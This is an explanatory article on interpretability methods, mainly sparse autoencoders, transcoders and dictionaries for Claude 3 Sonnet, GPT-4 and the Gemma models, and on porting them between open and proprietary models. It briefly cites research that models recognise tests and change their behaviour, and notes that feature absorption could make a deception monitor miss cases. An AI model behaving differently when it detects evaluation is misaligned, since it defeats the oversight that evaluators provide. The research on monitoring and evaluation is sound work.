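# Porting interpretability methods between open models and proprietary frontier models

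## What open and proprietary models let researchers see and publish

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. For a language model, that means finding out which concepts the model represents and how it computes the next word. To do this, researchers need the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The developer of a proprietary model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, keeps the parameters private, and outsiders see only the text the model produces.

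Some of the best-known interpretability results come from proprietary models, including Anthropic's search for readable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, but most researchers can work only on open-weight models. Researchers therefore have to port methods and results between the two. Porting means carrying a method, a trained tool or a finding from one kind of model to the other, much as programmers port software by adapting it to a different machine.

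### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that makes it easier to analyze. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, passing its vector through a large set of simple units called neurons.

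Both parts read from the vector and add their results back to it, so the vector at a position is always the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

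A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They change with every text, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Nelson Elhage's blog *Made of Bugs* describes a model with 96 layers, 12,288 numbers in the residual stream at each position and four times as many neurons in each MLP, which comes to about 4.7 million neurons, each with a value at every token. Someone who has the parameters can record all of these values, and can also silence or boost any of them during a run to see how the output changes. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) notes that this is much easier than doing the same experiment on a brain.

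### Features and dictionaries

Recording neurons is easier than interpreting them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active. One likely cause of these mixed responses is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. The combinations overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

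If that is right, the thing to look for is a direction in activation space, that is, a particular pattern across many neurons or across the residual stream. A direction that researchers have recovered in this way, and that ideally stands for one concept, is a feature. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and b is a constant. Almost all the f's are zero.

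Take the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses it in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) to explain how models recall facts. At the token "Jordan" the model already looks up basketball, and Chicago as well, before it is clear that the sentence will need a sport. Leaving out the constant, and with invented numbers, a dictionary might write the activation vector at that token as

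6 × *basketball* + 3 × *Chicago* + 2 × *the previous word is "Michael"*

All the other features in the dictionary, perhaps tens of thousands, are at zero. The number of active features, averaged over many tokens, is called L0 and is the usual measure of how sparse a dictionary is. On this token, three features are active. To steer the model, a researcher would set the activation of 6 to zero, or raise the activation of 3 to 20, and let the model continue from there. The dictionary holds only numbered directions, which people (or another language model) label after looking at the texts on which they are active. The sum never matches the vector exactly, and the difference is something the model computed that the dictionary does not capture.

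Researchers usually learn such a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, with negative values set to zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the vector. Training penalises both the squared error of the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They considered a dictionary good if people could say when each feature is active and how changing it affects later parts of the model, and if the features together accounted for a substantial share of what the layer does.

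An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, while a transcoder approximates a step of computation. The transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which reconstruct only their own layer's output, from cross-layer transcoders, whose features also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Transcoders make it possible to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the features active on one prompt led to the model's answer.

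The case against neurons may be weaker than this account suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that close to half of the active features in late layers were equivalent to single neurons. This analysis was possible because both the models and the transcoders were publicly available.

### Who can look inside

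Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that an open-weight model gives researchers a version that does not change, the full probability distribution over next tokens, and all the internal states. Researchers can record and alter the activations, then publish the code, the trained dictionary and the exact model version so that a sceptic can rerun the work. Michaelov and colleagues rate closed models as insufficient for research on internal mechanisms, and know of none that currently gives its users the internal states.

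Open-weight models only sometimes let researchers study where a representation came from. Doing so may require the training data or snapshots of the model taken during training, and the release of weights does not guarantee either. The Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM model families come with both. Large open models also need expensive hardware. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduces a shared service that lets researchers work on the internals of such models remotely. Training dictionaries is also expensive. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives this expense as the reason applications outside industry were limited, and releases a large set of ready-made dictionaries for Gemma 2.

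Outsiders can see a proprietary model's text output, but they can't tell how much of it comes from the language model itself, because a hidden system prompt, a filter or a search tool may have shaped it. The product also changes over time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers; the results shifted by as much as 60% between versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on them.

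Some outsiders get more access than the public, but usually not much more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Black-box access means sending in prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of output tokens or some activations. White-box access is complete, including the activations and the ability to retrain the model. Developers often limit outside evaluators to black-box access and give them days, not weeks, to test a model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box access is becoming untenable for tests of deception, because models increasingly recognise a test and adapt their behaviour to it. Developers do sometimes grant more access. The Future of Life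 Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access in 2024.

In practice, the developer's own staff do the interpretability work on proprietary models, and they decide what to publish. Their papers often leave out the model's size, the exact layer or the training data. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use token probabilities alone to work out details that developers regard as trade secrets, such as the width of a model's internal vectors. Concern about revealing such details probably explains many of the omissions. For example, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives the equations of its method in full. But it places an effect in "roughly the first third of the model" and describes the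 text behind its measurements as a thousand prompts from "a pretraining-like distribution". Someone rebuilding the method on Qwen has to choose the layers and the text themselves.

Anthropic's staff could also publish a trained dictionary for Claude, but it would be of little use to outside researchers, who don't have the activations to feed into it.

Companies that build proprietary models also publish interpretability research on open ones. Nanda has said that Google DeepMind's dictionary research was on Gemma 2, not on closed models as some had thought, and that his team uses open models wherever it can because this is good scientific practice and makes replication easier. He added that the team had not been able to release its data and had not made the effort to release its code. As he understood it at the time, OpenAI had done most of its dictionary work on the small, open GPT-2 and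 only the large-scale experiment on GPT-4, while all the Anthropic work he knew of was on proprietary models. Since then, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have reported on attribution graphs for the open models Gemma, Llama and GPT-2.

### A method, a trained tool, a finding

People can mean different things when they say that an interpretability result "carries over" to another model. One example is Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which uses a method called the Jacobian lens to turn an activation vector into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer, researchers measure how a tiny change to the residual stream there would shift the residual stream at the final layer, then average that effect over many positions and prompts to get a matrix. Multiplying an activation vector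 by its layer's matrix, and then applying the model's own final conversion into word scores, gives the list.

That recipe is the method, and nothing in it is specific to Claude, so porting it means following the same steps on another model. The port has succeeded if the result passes the same kind of test on the new model as on the old one. For a dictionary, Bricken and colleagues' three criteria are enough: the features are readable, changing them has predictable effects, and they account for a good share of the layer's work. The method hasn't failed if the new model represents different things.

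The matrices are trained for a particular model, so the *Jacobian Lens* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers lenses already fitted "for specific models". One simple reason is that models differ in the length of their vectors. The deeper reason is that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues explain. If the whole space and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated in the same way, the model would behave identically. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share an orientation, so the direction that represents *basketball* in Gemma would have no particular meaning in Llama.

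A tool built for one model may also work on a close relative. A chat model starts as a base model, which predicts plain text, and becomes an assistant through further training (post-training). It inherits the base model's parameters and many of its directions. Even so, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes adapting every base-model SAE to the chat version with additional training rather than relying on the originals to fit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a dictionary learned from pretraining text can differ from one learned from chats. A borrowed tool counts as working if it reconstructs the relative's activations about as well as those of its own model, at a similar L0, and if the old labels still describe when the features are active.

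Anthropic's researchers claim that Claude keeps the intermediate steps of its reasoning in a small set of representations that it can also put into words. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", Anthropic's researchers found that swapping the intermediate concept (France) in the middle layers changed the answer much more effectively than swapping the answer itself (Paris). On some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, however, the two swaps worked about equally well.

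A finding can carry over in its broad form but not in its details, so it helps to decide in advance which to test. A replication succeeds if the same experiment, including its interventions, gives the same result in a model with a different training history. There is some reason to expect this, since Anthropic reported in 2023 that features were "largely universal between different models", though its evidence came from small models. A negative result is harder to interpret. If a researcher fails to find a feature in Llama, Llama may lack the concept, or the dictionary may have missed it. The first explanation is more likely only if the dictionary has already passed its own tests.

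## Scaling a feature dictionary from a small model to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In autumn 2023, two groups published evidence that sparse autoencoders find readable features in language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer they had trained for the purpose. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied two small open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). By June 2024, Anthropic had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

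### The results from 2023

A one-layer transformer is a weak language model but a convenient test bed, because it probably has fewer features to find and each feature's effect on the output is close to linear, which makes it easy to calculate. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the MLP layer of one such model. One of the researchers then scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The scale ran to 14, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the researcher couldn't even form a guess.

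One of the features was active mainly on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron came close to matching it. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a near-copy of the feature, with activations that had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was lower, at 0.72. Much of the evidence for Anthropic's claim that features are largely universal comes from this comparison between two models with the same design and training data.

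Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual stream. GPT-4 described each feature from texts on which it was active, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activations. The features scored better than neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. The scores were modest in absolute terms, with the first five features in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

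The researchers also tested whether the features affected the model's output as expected. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", recorded the feature activations, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. They needed to copy fewer features than statistical components to bring the output equally close to the "Vanessa" version. Each autoencoder took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor, so repeating the work requires little hardware.

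Neel Nanda repeated Anthropic's experiment on an open one-layer model and released two of his autoencoders. He reproduced the core results, but more than half of his features were almost never active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction.

There were good reasons to doubt that the method would work on a large model. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) rose from 25 to 40. In the MLP layers, many of their features never became active. Bricken and colleagues worried about the cost of training. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters. Many of those features would be rare, so the autoencoder might need a substantial fraction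 of the text used to train the model, and could end up costing more to train than the model had. They were still optimistic, and Anthropic described the main remaining obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used much the same autoencoder as Bricken and colleagues had. The encoder computes the strength of each feature i:

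fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from these strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Training adjusts all the parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

Here x is the activation vector, a list of D numbers, and x̂ is its reconstruction. F is the number of features. The encoder uses the direction eᵢ to detect feature i, the constant aᵢ shifts the detection threshold, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. As before, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Double bars denote a vector's length. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, also called the L1 penalty, weighted by λ.

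The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower it by making every strength tiny and every direction long, without changing the reconstruction. Earlier autoencoders prevented this by fixing all the lengths at 1. In April 2024, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues dropped that rule and put the lengths into the penalty in *Update on how we train SAEs*.

Cunningham and colleagues used a single matrix for the encoder and decoder, so eᵢ and dᵢ were the same. Nanda let them differ and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean identical directions). His explanation is that the encoder has to distinguish a feature from similar ones, while the decoder only has to represent it. Templeton and colleagues also kept the two separate.

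The penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also makes the dictionary underestimate the strength of all the others, which is known as shrinkage. In the Michael Jordan example, suppose that the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the true strength of *basketball* is 6. Training then pushes f towards the value that minimises (6 − f)² + λf, which is 6 − λ/2. With λ = 1, *basketball* comes out at 5.5 instead of 6 and *Chicago* at 2.5 instead of 3, while any feature with a true strength below 0.5 disappears. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

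### Training the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used the post-trained version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was then in public use. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features. They also suspected that large models spread a single feature over several layers. An autoencoder on the residual stream receives the sum of the pieces from earlier layers, but it misses any piece that a later layer adds.

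Next they multiplied all the activations by one constant so that the average squared length of a vector equalled D. Their choice of λ = 5 has its intended effect only on activations of that scale. The training data resembled part of Claude's pretraining text and included no images and none of the human–assistant dialogues used in post-training.

Templeton and colleagues then had to decide how many features to train, and for how long. The computation required is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of computation, training more features means taking fewer steps. They trained many autoencoders with different combinations and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of computation. This loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation cut it by about the same percentage. The best number of features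 and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. They used these trends, called scaling laws, to set the number of steps for the largest dictionary, and extrapolated a similar trend to find a range of learning rates to try.

This procedure assumes that a lower loss means a better dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that this was usually true, but they called the loss only a proxy. In the April 2024 notes describing their training recipe, Conerly and colleagues also warned that the link between the loss and a dictionary's usefulness "may break down at sufficient scale".

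The three final dictionaries had 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) features. Each had an L0 below 300, and its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features, only a little over four times as many as the 4M dictionary, despite being about eight times its size.

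### Labelling and testing the features

To test a feature's label, the researchers had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand of the feature's activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the activating text). They did this in detail for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations matched their labels consistently, and weak ones less so. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

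These four features had simple meanings and were not a representative sample, so the comparison with neurons is better evidence about the dictionary as a whole. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features also did not duplicate individual neurons. Of those checked in the 1M dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

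A good label should also predict what happens when someone changes the feature. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and other programming errors. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, Claude produced an error message the code did not call for, and when they set it to a negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. They steered several other features the same way, and the one for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

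The same bridge feature provides the clearest evidence that features work across languages. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature was the most active feature on average in every language. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. They describe the language test as a basic check. They had trouble measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept comes up, because that requires an unbiased set of texts about the concept. Some features are narrower. Those for basic Python syntax carried over partly to Java but not to more distant programming languages such as Haskell.

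### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, this means slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

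A reconstruction can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining more general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Larger dictionaries split general features and add new ones. The 1M dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4M had two, and the 34M had eleven, while a group of earthquake features appeared only in the two larger dictionaries. Anyone looking for a concept in another model's dictionary therefore needs to know how many live features it has and what text it was trained on. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training text or in Claude's is the one that matters, because the two were so similar.

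The cost of filling the gaps is easy to estimate roughly. Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, so a dictionary has about 2 × width × features parameters, where the width is the number of values in an activation vector. For the largest dictionary in the one-layer study, that is

2 × 512 × 131,072 ≈ 134 million.

Anthropic has not disclosed the width of Claude 3 Sonnet. If it were 4,096, a width chosen only for illustration, the 34M dictionary would have

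2 × 4,096 × 33,554,432 ≈ 275 billion,

about 2,000 times as many. If the real width is twice as large, so is the dictionary.

By the frequency rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. At the same assumed width, that dictionary would have about 8 trillion parameters for one layer. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training text needed to rise in proportion to the number of features. If so, training computation would rise with the square of the number of features, and going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

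In "Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's researchers think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They say that finding all the features in all layers with this method would take much more computing power than training Claude did. They also had no independent standard for a correct dictionary, so they couldn't say how well they had balanced accuracy against sparsity.

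### OpenAI's route to GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the sparsity penalty altogether. Their encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f(x) = TopK(W(x − b))

W is the matrix of all the encoder directions, and b is the same constant vector that the decoder adds back. The loss is only the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². A researcher who wants 32 active features per token sets k to 32, whereas with the older method they would have to try different values of λ until L0 reached 32. TopK also avoids shrinkage, because nothing in the loss rewards smaller strengths. To check this, Gao and colleagues held the set of active features fixed in trained autoencoders and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. With the older method, the best strengths were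 larger on average than the encoder's, but there was no such bias with TopK.

The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated it is. JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind later used for its Gemma dictionaries, instead keeps every feature above a threshold, so the number of features can vary from token to token.

Gao and colleagues developed their method on the open GPT-2 small and on a series of increasingly large models built like GPT-4, up to GPT-4 itself. They report that results they tested on both were qualitatively similar. In GPT-4 they read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through, later than Anthropic's halfway point, and trained the final dictionary on 40 billion tokens. They split the autoencoder into 512 parts to train it and wrote code to skip multiplications by zero.

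OpenAI's biggest practical advance was reducing the share of dead features, which reached as much as 90% in test runs without countermeasures. Two changes solved most of the problem. First, each feature's encoder and decoder directions start out the same but can diverge during training. Second, an extra loss term trains the dead features closest to activating at each step (typically 512 of them) to reconstruct the main reconstruction's error. This term adds about 10% to the training compute. In the 16-million-feature dictionary, only 7% of the features were dead, which OpenAI, like Anthropic, defined as not activating in 10 million tokens.

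| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features (approx.) | Parameters if the width were 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 9 billion |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4M | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 34 billion |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 275 billion |
| GPT-4, 16M | 16 million | 7% | 15 million | 130 billion |

OpenAI's dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more working features. The parameter counts are only for comparison, because GPT-4's width is also undisclosed.

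Gao and colleagues criticized the kind of scaling law that Anthropic had used, which finds the lowest loss for a given compute budget. That makes sense for a language model, because people want its predictions, but people want a dictionary for its features, and a larger dictionary reconstructs more easily whether or not its features are good. So they also trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65 for GPT-4, and 0.6 for GPT-2. At that rate, the jump to a billion live features would take about 1,500 times as much computation, rather than 7,000. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend can't continue forever, because each feature would eventually get almost no training text. They didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-feature dictionary until its error stopped falling.

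For GPT-4 they fitted a formula for the final error with n features, k of them active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activation vector would give an error of 1. For k = 32, the formula gives about 0.36 with a million features and 0.30 with 16 million. The second term doesn't depend on n and equals 0.20 at k = 32, so no number of features would bring the error below 0.20. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor. They suggest that part of the activations may be noise, or structure that a sum of sparse features can't represent. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more features to reach the same error at the same k.

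### Measuring whether a dictionary is good

A dictionary can reproduce activations with low error and still miss information that the model uses to predict text. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the dictionary's reconstruction, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The more usual measure compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The same dictionary scores 98.2% this way, but Gao and colleagues distrust the measure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Bricken and colleagues used the measure on an MLP layer, where their 4,096-feature dictionary scored 79% and their largest scored 94.5%. These scores can't be compared with the 98.2%, because zeroing an MLP layer and zeroing the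 whole residual stream do very different amounts of damage.

OpenAI ran three other tests, and most of the results came from GPT-2 small. The first used 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, to see whether any single feature could do each one. The second checked whether a simple pattern of tokens could predict when a feature would be active. The pattern had to match where the feature was active and not match elsewhere, because an explanation that is too broad can otherwise score well. In earlier OpenAI work, a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" got a high score for an explanation that covered every "stop". The third test removed one feature at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. Removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate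 of the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all these tests. Allowing more active features improved the classification results up to a point and narrowed the effects of removing a feature, but simple token patterns explained the features less well. In GPT-4 the researchers found features for concepts that appeared in several languages and for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning. They trained and tested on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

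### What Anthropic and OpenAI released

OpenAI published its training code and a full set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, so outsiders can rerun the method on an open model and compare the results. For GPT-4 it released only a viewer showing texts that activate each feature. It did not release the 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4's activations or the model's width.

Anthropic published a similar browser for the Claude features, along with the equations, the dictionary sizes and the value of λ. Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size, left the units off some of their graphs and showed text with a simplified tokenizer, citing safety and competition.

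## Choosing a published dictionary for an open model: Gemma Scope and its successors

Researchers studying an open model often don't need to train their own dictionary, because other groups have published theirs. Google DeepMind has released two large collections, Gemma Scope (2024) for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) for Gemma 3. Each offers many dictionaries for the same model, and a poor choice can make a concept seem absent when the model does represent it.

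### What Google DeepMind released

For the first collection, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output, and the post-MLP residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also trained SAEs on the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. Each SAE comes in several versions with different L0, which brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

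Training each SAE required activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations at one site in one layer take up about 100 tebibytes per 8 billion tokens, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as recomputing them. They also estimated that the project used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

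*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites, plus transcoders. Some of the transcoders are skip transcoders, which add a direct linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so the features only have to account for the rest. The collection also includes crosscoders, which are SAEs that work on several layers at once (here four) and can find concepts spread across them. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270M and 1B models, because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

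### JumpReLU: a threshold for each feature

Both collections use JumpReLU SAEs. The encoder first computes a score for each feature i, just as in the autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet:

zᵢ = eᵢ · x + aᵢ

It then compares the score with a threshold θᵢ, which training sets separately for each feature:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose *basketball* scores 6 and *tennis* scores 1.5 at the token "Jordan". Tennis has nothing to do with the sentence, but its direction overlaps slightly with basketball's. An ordinary ReLU keeps both scores, so the dictionary wrongly includes tennis. Lowering both constants aᵢ by 1.5 would remove tennis but also cut basketball to 4.5. JumpReLU, with thresholds of 1 for basketball and 2 for tennis, keeps basketball at 6 and sets tennis to 0. It would also keep a passing mention of basketball that scored only 1.5, because that is above basketball's threshold.

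The training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The penalty depends on how many features are active, not how strongly, so it doesn't cause the shrinkage that affected Anthropic's dictionaries. But it makes the thresholds hard to train. On most tokens, a small change to a threshold has no effect, so the usual training procedure gives no indication of which way to move it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) solved this by estimating the effect from tokens where a feature's score is very close to its threshold, since a small change there could switch the feature on or off.

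At three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as well as OpenAI's TopK method at the same L0, and often slightly better. Human raters found the two methods' features about equally easy to interpret. Both methods produced a few features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be hard to interpret. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that eliminated such features.

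### Feature absorption and Matryoshka training

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more serious fault in the first Gemma Scope. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S fairly reliably, but it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Another feature, specific to "short", activated instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. When the researchers switched off this second feature, the model's ability to name the first letter dropped sharply. When they first removed only the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

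Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they trace it to the sparsity penalty. Describing "short" accurately takes two features, *starts with S* and *short*. The SAE can activate only *short* if it builds the S direction into that feature. The reconstruction is just as good, and L0 is lower. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or L0 did not remove it. Someone who used such a general feature to monitor a model for deception could miss the cases that a more specific feature had absorbed.

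Google DeepMind trained the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 with a version of the Matryoshka method, named after Russian nesting dolls, to reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and required the first few thousand to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. Leaving out a term that revives dead features, the loss is

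loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group of features, x̂₂ the next larger group, and x̂ₙ all of them. The smallest group has no room for a feature as specific as *short*. If *starts with S* is in that group, it has to be active on "short" for the first reconstruction to come out right, and *short* then has no reason to include the S direction.

Bussmann and colleagues tested an SAE with 65,536 features in five nested groups on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without the nested groups. Its reconstruction was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

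The evidence doesn't fully support the claim in Google DeepMind's announcement that the method resolves "certain flaws" of the first release. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka training fixes feature splitting, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that two training runs may still produce different features. Anyone using a feature as a detector should test it on examples of the concept chosen independently of the dictionary, and examine the ones it misses.

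### Site, width, L0 and model version

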